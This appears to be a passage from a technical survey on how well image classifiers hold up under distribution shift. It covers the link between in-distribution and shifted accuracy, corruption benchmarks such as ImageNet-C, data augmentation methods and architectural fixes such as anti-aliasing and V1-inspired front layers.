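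How well ID accuracy predicts accuracy under shift also depends on how researchers measure ID accuracy. An early version of the wildlife dataset split photographs at random between training and ID testing. The cameras shoot in bursts, so nearly identical frames of one animal ended up in both sets. With this split, pretrained models all had high ID accuracy, but their accuracy on new cameras varied widely. The relationship between ID accuracy and accuracy on new cameras became clearer when the dataset's makers split the photographs by date.

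In a related check, *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger models in the DeiT3 family of vision transformers lost less accuracy as the benchmark's distortions grew stronger. But after controlling for ID accuracy, it found a correlation of −0.358 between model size and OOD accuracy. The larger models' advantage therefore came from their better ID accuracy, as the linear trend would predict, although this evidence comes from only one model family.

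### A case in which the line follows from a calculation

Miller and colleagues derived the line in a simple setting with two equally common classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. Each image is a list *x* of *d* numbers. The images of one class scatter around a centre *μ* and those of the other around −*μ*, with the same standard deviation *σ* in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the spread to

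$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+c\,\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma$$

where Δ is a random direction of length 1, *α* and *c* set how the centre moves, and *γ* sets how the spread changes. A linear classifier with weights *θ* answers with the sign of *θ*ᵀ*x*. For images with *y* = 1, this sum has mean *θ*ᵀ*μ* and standard deviation ‖*θ*‖*σ*, so the classifier's accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\|\theta\|\sigma}\right)$$

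Putting in the shifted values gives

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\|\theta\|\sigma}+\frac{c}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\|\theta\|}\right)$$

The probit function undoes Φ. The first term is then *α*/*γ* times the probit of the ID accuracy. The second depends on how far the classifier's weights point in the random direction Δ, and in a space with many dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

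$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})\right|\le\frac{c}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

So all linear classifiers lie close to a line with slope *α*/*γ* on the probit scale. With *α* = 0.7 and *γ* = 1, the line maps an ID accuracy of 90% to 81.5% under shift, and 99% to 94.8%. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, with *c* = 0.5 and *σ* = 1, a classifier has at least a 95% chance of lying within 0.025 of the line on the probit scale, which is at most about one percentage point of accuracy.

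The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. An attacker violates this assumption by choosing Δ after seeing *θ*. Pretraining can violate it in a way that improves accuracy if the extra images contain information about the shift.

It also matters that the spread changes by the same factor in every direction. Suppose a coarse feature of an image averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while a fine detail averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone is right 97.7% of the time. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features lowers accuracy to 92.1% for the classifier that uses the coarse feature and 57.9% for the one that uses the fine detail. If the noise in each feature instead matches that feature's spread, both classifiers fall to 92.1%.

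This may explain why Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 breaks the trend. When Miller and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with noise that varied in the same way as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The result supports the explanation, but they have no theory of why artificial fog follows the line so closely.

### How the choice of models makes or hides a trend

R² depends on how widely the models in the plot vary in accuracy. Suppose shifted accuracy is always 10 points below ID accuracy, apart from random scatter with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' ID accuracies are spread evenly from 20% to 95%, R² is 0.99. If they are spread evenly from 94% to 96%, R² is 0.08, although the line and the scatter are the same. A plot that runs from logistic regression to the best deep networks can therefore have a high R² and still be little help in choosing between two good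 models.

Models can also lie off the line for trivial reasons. Replacing a random half of the two-class classifier's answers with coin flips lowers its ID accuracy from 99% to 74.5% and its accuracy under shift from 94.8% to 72.4%. The line predicts 67.8% under shift at that ID accuracy, so the altered classifier has an effective robustness of 4.6 points. Miller and colleagues point out this loophole and limit their main conjecture to models trained in the standard way, by minimising the average error on ID images.

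Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the way earlier studies chose their models hid downward trends. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points. They then retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the training images), which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital.

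The differences in in-distribution (ID) accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues trained about 24,000 more classifiers with a method that pushes each one to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracy. In some groups, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

Next they made the pattern disappear by keeping only the ordinary classifiers retrained for ten epochs and putting all ten groups in one plot. The points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same shape in a large 2022 study and had seen no trade-off between the two accuracies.

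Choosing models by their ID accuracy has a similar effect, because it discards models with lower ID accuracy but better results on other data. For example, when Miller and colleagues stopped each model's training on Camelyon17 according to its accuracy on ID validation images, R² rose from 0.39 to 0.77.

### Why better ID accuracy can do harm

OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises whenever a feature predicts the label in the training images but is misleading elsewhere. Suppose one classifier separates cows from camels by shape and is right 85% of the time everywhere. Another uses only the background, which gives the right answer in 95% of the training photographs but only 40% of the new ones. A model that uses the background for some pictures and shape for the rest falls between the two, and it loses 4.5 points under shift for each point of ID accuracy it gains by relying more on the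 background. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where adding a misleading feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error if the shift is large enough.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can also be enough to make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative. For example, a model may memorise mislabelled training pictures by an irrelevant detail, such as the camera's date stamp. Its ID accuracy can still rise if longer training also improves its use of the relevant features, but the memorised rule causes errors on new pictures with different date stamps. They prove a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under such conditions.

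These results show that inverse trends exist, but not that they are common. Teney and colleagues studied only Camelyon17 in depth and changed only the last layer of each network. They found inverse trends of varying strength on four of five further datasets, but one of the clearest cases is a text dataset and another, Waterbirds, combines birds and backgrounds artificially. They acknowledge that the frequency of inverse trends is hard to estimate. The trade-off on the tumour task is also not fixed, since the best methods for that task use extra knowledge about it and exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiments.

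Miller and colleagues say that choosing the model with the best in-distribution accuracy is enough where the linear trend holds. Teney and colleagues reply that nobody can know in advance whether the trend holds for a new task. Their advice to measure performance on several distributions seems safer, and even a modest set of labelled images from the new setting could reveal a large inverse trend.

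### Why no method helped on every shift

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and his co-authors reached a more favourable conclusion about artificial corruptions than Taori and colleagues did. They tested methods on four new datasets with changes including style, blurriness, geographic location and camera operation. Larger models and artificial augmentation improved accuracy on some of these real shifts, contrary to earlier claims that such gains did not carry over. No method helped consistently with every shift, and some consistently helped with changes in texture and fine image detail but not with others, such as a change of location.

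Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test sets. Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, to their comparison. The ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment, which had gained almost nothing on ImageNetV2, had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. An adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than the same model with ordinary training. Among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training, accuracy on corrupted images correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-R at 0.76.

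Some models trained on very large collections did even better on ImageNet-R, with an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. But those collections may contain paintings and cartoons, in which case some of the test images resembled the training data.

The results are probably uneven because the shifts change different things. Augmentation alters the surface of a picture but keeps the object, roughly as painting a dog or photographing it with a shaky hand does. In a new country, schools and shops are built differently, and adding noise or changing colours doesn't turn one building design into another. A method that teaches a model to ignore texture can therefore improve accuracy on paintings without improving accuracy on satellite images of Africa.

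### Corruption scores as evidence about other shifts

For ordinary ImageNet models, a corruption score often adds little information beyond clean accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that, for many corruptions, the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy is closer to a line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, so ranking these models by either accuracy will often give nearly the same order. The useful information is how far a model lies above or below that line, which raw accuracy and mCE do not isolate.

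The same problem affects claims that performance on one test set predicts performance on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, removes the effect of in-distribution performance before correlating results on different shifted test sets. Agnihotri and colleagues did not do this when they correlated performance under artificial corruptions with performance in real bad weather.

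With that control, how well corruption robustness predicts accuracy under shift depends on the type of shift. It is reasonable evidence about accuracy on compressed video frames and, for some methods, on paintings and toys. It is weak evidence about accuracy on a re-collected ImageNet test set, and almost no evidence about accuracy on the unusual viewpoints and backgrounds of ObjectNet. A hospital therefore has to test a tumour classifier on its own slides to know how well it will work there.

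## What data augmentation does to corruption robustness

Most attempts to make classifiers robust to corruption use data augmentation. Training on noisy images works very well for the kind of noise in the training set, but the benefit can disappear when the noise changes in a way people hardly notice.

### Training on one distortion at a time

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and networks sorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patterned mask that limited further visual processing, and then clicked on a category. The experiments covered twelve kinds of distortion in 82,880 laboratory trials. Three standard networks that had not been trained on distortions did about as well as people on greyscale pictures and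 pictures with reversed colours, but worse on the other ten kinds. One of these networks labelled almost every picture with strong noise "bottle".

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images, one network per distortion. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. People had still done better than networks in the earlier *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, but those networks had been trained on ordinary images first and only later fine-tuned on distorted ones.

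The specialised networks did not become robust to distortions they had not been trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and the two look much alike to a person. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 6.25% on uniform noise, which is chance level. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on eight distortions at once, including one of the two noises but not the other. These networks did well on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out, compared with above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

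Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) note in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that the noise in these experiments was very strong. Geirhos and colleagues first reduced each picture's contrast to 30%. At the third-strongest level, they then added uniform noise between −0.35 and 0.35, which has a standard deviation of 0.35/√3 = 0.20. This is like adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.20/0.3 = 0.67 to a full-contrast picture, compared with 0.38 for the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The experiments therefore show that robustness to one type of strong noise need not carry over to another, but milder noise could behave differently.

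### Low and high spatial frequencies

Training on noise can also make a network less robust to other corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) explains this through spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across a picture. A sky that gradually darkens towards the top is a low-frequency pattern, and fur or gravel is a high-frequency one. The Fourier transform rewrites any picture as a sum of striped waves, each with its own frequency, direction and strength.

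To find out which frequencies matter to a network, Yin and colleagues add one wave at a time to the test pictures:

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here *X* is the clean picture and *U*ᵢⱼ is a wave with norm 1, whose frequency and direction depend on *i* and *j*. The number *v* sets the wave's size, and *r* is randomly 1 or −1. A heat map shows the network's error rate for each wave, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. A bright patch near the edge means that fine stripes cause many errors.

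Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures fine detail but hardly affects the broad pattern of light and dark. Many kinds of blur also remove or change fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies.

The heat maps fit this division. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise or adversarial examples were much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. Adversarial training probably has the same effect as noise training because attacks on an ordinary network also change high frequencies a lot relative to what photographs contain.

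A made-up classifier of cats and dogs with two independent Gaussian features shows how the trade-off arises. The coarse feature averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The fine feature averages 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best linear classifier weights each feature by its average for cats divided by its variance, giving weights of 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features during training raises the variances to 1.25 and 0.26, which changes the best weights to 0.8 and 0.77. Fog might then remove the difference between cats and dogs in the coarse feature but leave the fine feature intact.

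| Training | Clean | Noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 98.7% | 68.7% | 96.3% |
| Noisy pictures | 88.2% | 83.6% | 57.6% |

Training on noise makes the classifier rely on the coarse feature, the one that fog destroys. Real networks can use far more features and lose much less clean accuracy, but Yin and colleagues measured accuracy changes in the same directions on CIFAR-10-C.

### The effect on each corruption

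The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities. AutoAugment is a mixture of image operations, such as rotations and colour changes, that a search algorithm selected for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because both are among the benchmark's corruptions.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
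|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
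| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Average accuracy across corruptions can obscure large losses on individual ones. At the highest severity of reduced contrast, Ford and colleagues measured 85.7% accuracy for an ordinary network, 55.3% for an adversarially trained one and 19.4% for one trained with Gaussian noise. Noise training also lowered accuracy on motion blur by 3.6 points.

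Noise training and adversarial training both raised average accuracy, but adversarial training worsened the mCE. Yin and colleagues computed the mCE relative to the ordinary network instead of AlexNet, so the ordinary network scores 100. Noise training scored 98 and adversarial training scored 108, because the mCE heavily penalises new errors on easy corruptions. For example, the ordinary network mislabels 5.1% of images with altered brightness, while the adversarially trained network mislabels 13.0%, giving it a corruption error of 255 on brightness.

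Noise training has a similar effect on ImageNet. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 44.9% to 69.6% on Gaussian noise and from 41.9% to 52.2% on frosted glass blur, but lowered it from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on reduced contrast.

Adversarial training gave worse results on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 29.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one, with especially large losses on fog and contrast. Much of this gap comes from lower accuracy on clean pictures, which was 60.5% for the adversarially trained network and 75.2% for the ordinary one. Corruption lowered accuracy by about 31 points for the adversarially trained network and 36 for the ordinary one.

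### How far the frequency explanation goes

Yin and colleagues produced a similar trade-off without training on noise. They trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network on images with the fine, high-frequency detail filtered out. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on frosted glass blur but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. This is good evidence that the frequencies a network uses affect which corruptions it can handle.

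The explanation that training on noise protects against corruption at similar frequencies works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly the benchmark's fog changes each frequency and trained a network on random noise with the same strengths. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but it was less accurate on fog than an ordinary network at every severity, scoring 90.9% versus 96.1% at the mildest and 46.3% versus 74.3% at the strongest.

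Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns because so much of the information in photographs is at low frequencies. Another likely reason is that two corruptions can have the same strength at each frequency and still look different. Fog covers the picture smoothly, whereas random noise with the same frequencies is a mix of unrelated waves.

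Factors other than noise training also change which frequencies a network is sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured this sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the input gradient, which describes how the model responds to a small change in each pixel. They found that the sensitivity depended on the dataset, training method and architecture. Adding a penalty on chosen frequencies during training changed the sensitivity and improved accuracy in their robustness tests.

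### Tuning the noise

Earlier studies had found that training on noise brought little or no benefit on other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues got much better results by choosing the noise strength more carefully. They fine-tuned a normally trained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch and leaving the rest clean. The best standard deviation they tried was about 0.5, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

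Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Because the benchmark includes noise, the fairer test leaves out its three noise types. On that test, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Mixing weaker and stronger noise gave only 45.2%, although the mixture used exactly the five noise strengths in ImageNet-C.

Rusak and colleagues also trained against the most harmful noise they could find. In adversarial noise training, a small second network, the generator, turns random numbers into noise, and the two networks have opposite aims:

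$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_{\phi}}\big[L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),y\big)\big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon$$

The generator's weights *φ* determine the distribution *p* of the noise *δ*. Training adjusts *φ* to raise the classifier's loss *L* and the classifier's weights *θ* to lower it. The size *ε* of the noise is fixed. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each picture, but here the generator doesn't take the picture as input. In the basic version, it produces the noise for each pixel independently. Half of the pictures in each batch are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator, and 20% have noise from earlier generators so that the classifier can still handle it.

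Adversarial noise training made the classifier far more robust to noise. The median size of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error was 39 for the ordinary network, 75 after tuned Gaussian training and 137 after adversarial noise training. Although the tolerable amount of noise almost doubled from Gaussian to adversarial training, accuracy on the blur, weather and digital corruptions in ImageNet-C rose only from 47.1% to 47.7%.

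### Mixing many operations

Researchers who wanted broader robustness turned to more varied augmentation. Networks tend to memorise the particular distortions in their training set. Applying many operations in a row adds variety but soon ruins the image. *AugMix* (2019) therefore runs several short chains of operations on the image in parallel and blends the results.

A typical set-up has three chains, each with one to three random operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels. The new picture is

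$$x_{\text{aug}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,h_i(x)$$

where *hᵢ* is the *i*th of *k* chains. The weights *wᵢ* are random and add up to 1, and *m* is a random share of the original picture *x*. Training makes two such pictures for every original and compares the network's predicted class probabilities for the three. If these are *p*, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *M* is their average, the loss is

$$L(p,y)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac13\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\Big]$$

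The first term is the usual loss on the original picture. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The sum in brackets, divided by three, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and *λ* sets its weight in the loss. If a network choosing between cat and dog gives "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.19. The divergence is zero whenever the three probabilities are the same, even if the network always gives the same wrong answer, so training needs the first term as well.

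DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, distorts each photograph by passing it through a neural network built to compress or enlarge images, after randomly altering that network's weights and internal signals. The output has strange colours, smears and textures, but a person can usually still recognise the object. These distortions are hard to describe, so it is hard to judge whether they overlap with a test corruption.

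PixMix blends training photographs with structurally complex pictures, such as fractals, by repeatedly adding or multiplying their pixel values. PRIME draws random transformations from a few mathematical families: filters that change spatial frequencies, smooth warps that move pixels, and curves that change colours. It then mixes them much as AugMix does. PRIME therefore specifies broad families and limits on strength instead of a list of familiar photo-editing operations.

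The next table compares several methods on ResNet-50. Rusak and colleagues report accuracies, so the mCE values in their rows are approximated by dividing the average error by AlexNet's average error of 78.9%. For the ordinary network this gives 77, close to the published 76.7. An asterisk marks accuracies that benefit from training on noise similar to the test noise.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy without noise types | mCE | Source |
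|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% | 77 | Rusak and colleagues |
| Ordinary and stylised pictures | 45.2% | 46.6% | 69 | Rusak and colleagues |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 50.4% | 66 | Rusak and colleagues |
| Tuned Gaussian noise | 49.4%* | 47.1% | 64 | Rusak and colleagues |
| Adversarial noise | 51.1%* | 47.7% | 62 | Rusak and colleagues |
| Adversarial noise with local patterns, and stylised pictures | 52.6% | 50.6% | 60 | Rusak and colleagues |
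| DeepAugment | – | – | 60.4 | *The Many Faces of Robustness* |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | – | – | 53.6 | *The Many Faces of Robustness* |

Tuned noise beats AugMix on the whole benchmark, but AugMix is 3.3 points better without the noise corruptions, so their ranking depends on how much of the test is noise. Combining methods with different strengths gives the best results, which fits Yin and colleagues' suggestion that varied augmentation should reduce the trade-offs.

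### General invariance or anticipation of the test

A network can score higher on ImageNet-C because it has learned to ignore superficial changes in general, or because its training augmentation happened to resemble the test corruptions. AugMix leaves out operations such as contrast and brightness changes to keep its training separate from the test. However, Rusak and colleagues point out that it still includes posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels and produces images that look JPEG-compressed.

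Mintun and colleagues tried to measure this similarity in the same way as when they built ImageNet-C-bar, describing each transformation by its average effect *f* on a trained network. The distance between an augmentation method and a test corruption *c* is then

$$d(A,c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-f(c)\big\|$$

where *A* is a large random sample of the transformations that the method can produce. (If the corruption itself is random, *f*(*c*) is an average over many draws.) The minimum matters because a varied method may produce something like blur only occasionally. If one transformation in a thousand resembles blur, a network that trains on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures still sees about 1,300 such examples in each pass. Comparing the method's average transformation with blur would miss them.

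Mintun and colleagues found that networks tended to make fewer errors on corruptions that were similar to their training augmentations. Several methods that had done well on ImageNet-C also brought smaller gains on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions were chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. This suggests that part of the progress on ImageNet-C came from using augmentations that resemble its corruptions. However, the study measured similarity using a trained network, so the measure may not capture similarities that affect other networks.

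An experiment that Yin and colleagues designed for a different purpose also suggests that robustness spreads mostly between similar corruptions. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on all but one of the benchmark's corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Across the 13 corruptions they could test, accuracy averaged 91.9%, compared with 76.4% for ordinary training. Accuracy rose 36 points on impulse noise and 28 on frosted glass blur, both of which closely resemble other corruptions in the benchmark. It rose only 0.6 points on fog and fell 0.9 on brightness, though ordinary networks already did well on these two, which left less room for improvement.

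The experiment also suggests that Geirhos and colleagues' result may not hold in every setting. In their tests, a network trained on one kind of noise performed close to chance on another. In Yin and colleagues' tests, a network trained on other kinds of noise reached 90.2% accuracy on impulse noise. The two studies used different images, networks and noise strengths, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

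Even a barely visible difference between training and test images can undo the benefit of noise training. Ford and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian noise and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise directly, but 10% on the benchmark's published files, which are lightly JPEG-compressed. Across the corruptions they could test, noise training raised accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% without compression, but only from 38.8% to 42.7% on the published files. The network had evidently learned something specific to uncompressed noise. Compression also removed the harm that noise training did on other corruptions. On fog, noise training lowered average accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0% without compression, but left it at about 52% with compression.

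Other results are harder to explain by similarity between the augmentations and the test corruptions. AutoAugment was optimised for clean accuracy, but it improved accuracy on every CIFAR-10-C corruption except pixelation, even without its brightness and contrast operations. Rusak and colleagues found that training with tuned Gaussian noise improved accuracy on ImageNet-C by 4.8 points even when they excluded all noise corruptions from the evaluation. Augmentation therefore teaches some invariance beyond the exact distortions used in training. This invariance seems to extend to corruptions that affect similar image features, which is much narrower than human robustness.

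### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods change the training procedure instead of adding more kinds of distorted images. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, added a penalty that encourages the first three layers of a ResNet-18 to respond the same way to an image and a copy without its high frequencies. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.8% on blur but fell from 51.5% to 49.6% on noise. Mean accuracy over all corruptions rose from 68.3% to 68.6%, an increase small enough to be chance.

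Removing high frequencies is a form of blurring, so the gain on blur is unsurprising. The loss on noise does not fit the simple frequency explanation, in which any training that favours low frequencies should protect against noise. A network can evidently learn to give the same response when fine detail is missing and still make errors when noise replaces that detail. A second method in the paper, which trains the network to represent pictures of the same class similarly, raised the mean to 69.1% but also slightly reduced accuracy on noise.

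*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) changes how a network's first layer is trained. Each channel in this layer detects one small pattern across the picture. Early in training, the method compares each channel's responses to clean and corrupted copies of the same pictures. It keeps the half of the channels whose responses change least and replaces the others with altered copies of these, for example by flipping their kernels. Training then continues as usual. The extra computation is negligible, and the finished network is no slower.

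Yang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C-bar as well as ImageNet-C. The table gives some of their mCE values before and after applying it:

| Network or training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| Mixup | 71.7 → 68.1 | 71.4 → 71.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |
| VGG19 | 81.6 → 79.7 | 84.6 → 81.1 |
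| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |

Across the paper's eleven ImageNet comparisons, the method lowered mCE by an average of 3.7 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar, where mCE rose slightly in four comparisons. The benefit is therefore mostly specific to ImageNet-C, the older benchmark, though VGG19 and ConvNeXt are exceptions. The method also reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%.

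The starting values in the same table favour augmentation more. Compared with ordinary ResNet-50 training, AugMix lowered the mCE by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. Mixup, which trains on blends of two photographs and their labels, lowered it by 5.0 and 8.0 points, so neither method's gains shrank on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar. However, this version of AugMix was much weaker on ImageNet-C than the one Rusak and colleagues tested, with an mCE of 72.8 compared with about 66, so the two versions may also differ in how well they generalise to dissimilar corruptions.

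Suppress and Diversify, the newest method, scores lower on ImageNet-C than two older ones. With strong augmentation, it reached an average accuracy of 46.3%, while Rusak and colleagues measured 48.3% for AugMix and 49.4% for tuned Gaussian noise in 2020. Its advantage is that it can be combined with other methods with almost no overhead.

Yang and colleagues also tested their method on six segmentation networks, using both artificial corruptions and real bad weather. The method raised the average segmentation score by 4.1 points on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images, but by only 0.9 points on the real conditions in ACDC. Mask2Former gained the most on the artificial corruptions, at 6.3 points, but lost 0.2 points in real conditions.

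## What the network's architecture does to robustness

Data augmentation trains a network to tolerate a change by showing it examples, but designers can also build some of that tolerance into the architecture. Some standard parts of convolutional networks make them more fragile than they need to be, and researchers have found partial fixes. It is harder to tell whether replacing convolution with self-attention helps, because transformers are usually trained differently too.

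### Blurring before downsampling

A convolutional network shrinks its feature maps several times. ResNet-50, for example, reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid. Each shrinking step typically keeps every second value in each direction. Patterns too fine for this spacing turn into false coarser ones, an effect called aliasing. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, compares it to wheels that seem to spin backwards in films.

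Zhang illustrates the problem with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, a common way to shrink a feature map, takes the larger value of each pair and gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one position, the pairs change and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. To reduce this difference, the network can first take the maximum of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, then blur the result before dropping every second value. With blur weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer.

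In a ResNet-50, the widest filter Zhang tested on ImageNet lowered the mCE from 76.4 to 73.4. Average error on ImageNet-C fell by 2.5 percentage points, while clean accuracy rose by less than one point, so most of the gain was specific to corrupted images. Error fell most on noise and pixelation, as expected from a filter that stops fine detail from turning into false patterns. Predictions also became more stable on the slowly changing sequences of ImageNet-P, where the mean flip rate fell from 58.0 to 51.2.

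Training on shifted pictures can give a network much of the tolerance to shifts that a blur filter provides. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary VGG network gave two shifted copies of a picture the same label 88.1% of the time. Training on shifted pictures raised this to 96.6%, using a wide blur filter instead raised it to 98.1%, and doing both raised it to 98.8%.

The built-in tolerance is incomplete, however. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested anti-aliased ImageNet networks on pictures placed inside a larger frame, at different sizes from those in training. A one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time. The networks were stable only on pictures similar to their training images. Removing the downsampling altogether can restore the invariance, as *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural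 networks* (2020) notes, but this takes far more computation and memory.

### A first layer modelled on the visual cortex

People recognise objects in many corrupted images that networks misclassify, so some researchers have copied parts of the primate visual system. Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), compared networks with recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process images. Networks with a layer that better matched V1 were more robust to adversarial attacks. The researchers then built VOneNets, in which a fixed model of V1 replaces the first layers of a convolutional network.

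The fixed part of a VOneNet contains Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular width and direction. It also imitates two kinds of V1 cell and adds random noise to their responses. The later layers learn in the usual way. The DiCarlo Lab, which developed the model, reports that VOneNets outperformed the networks they were built from by 18% and the best existing methods by 3%. The benchmark combines adversarial attacks with common corruptions, so these figures don't measure how much the design helps with corruptions alone. It is also hard to tell how much the filters contribute, since adding noise during training improves robustness by itself.

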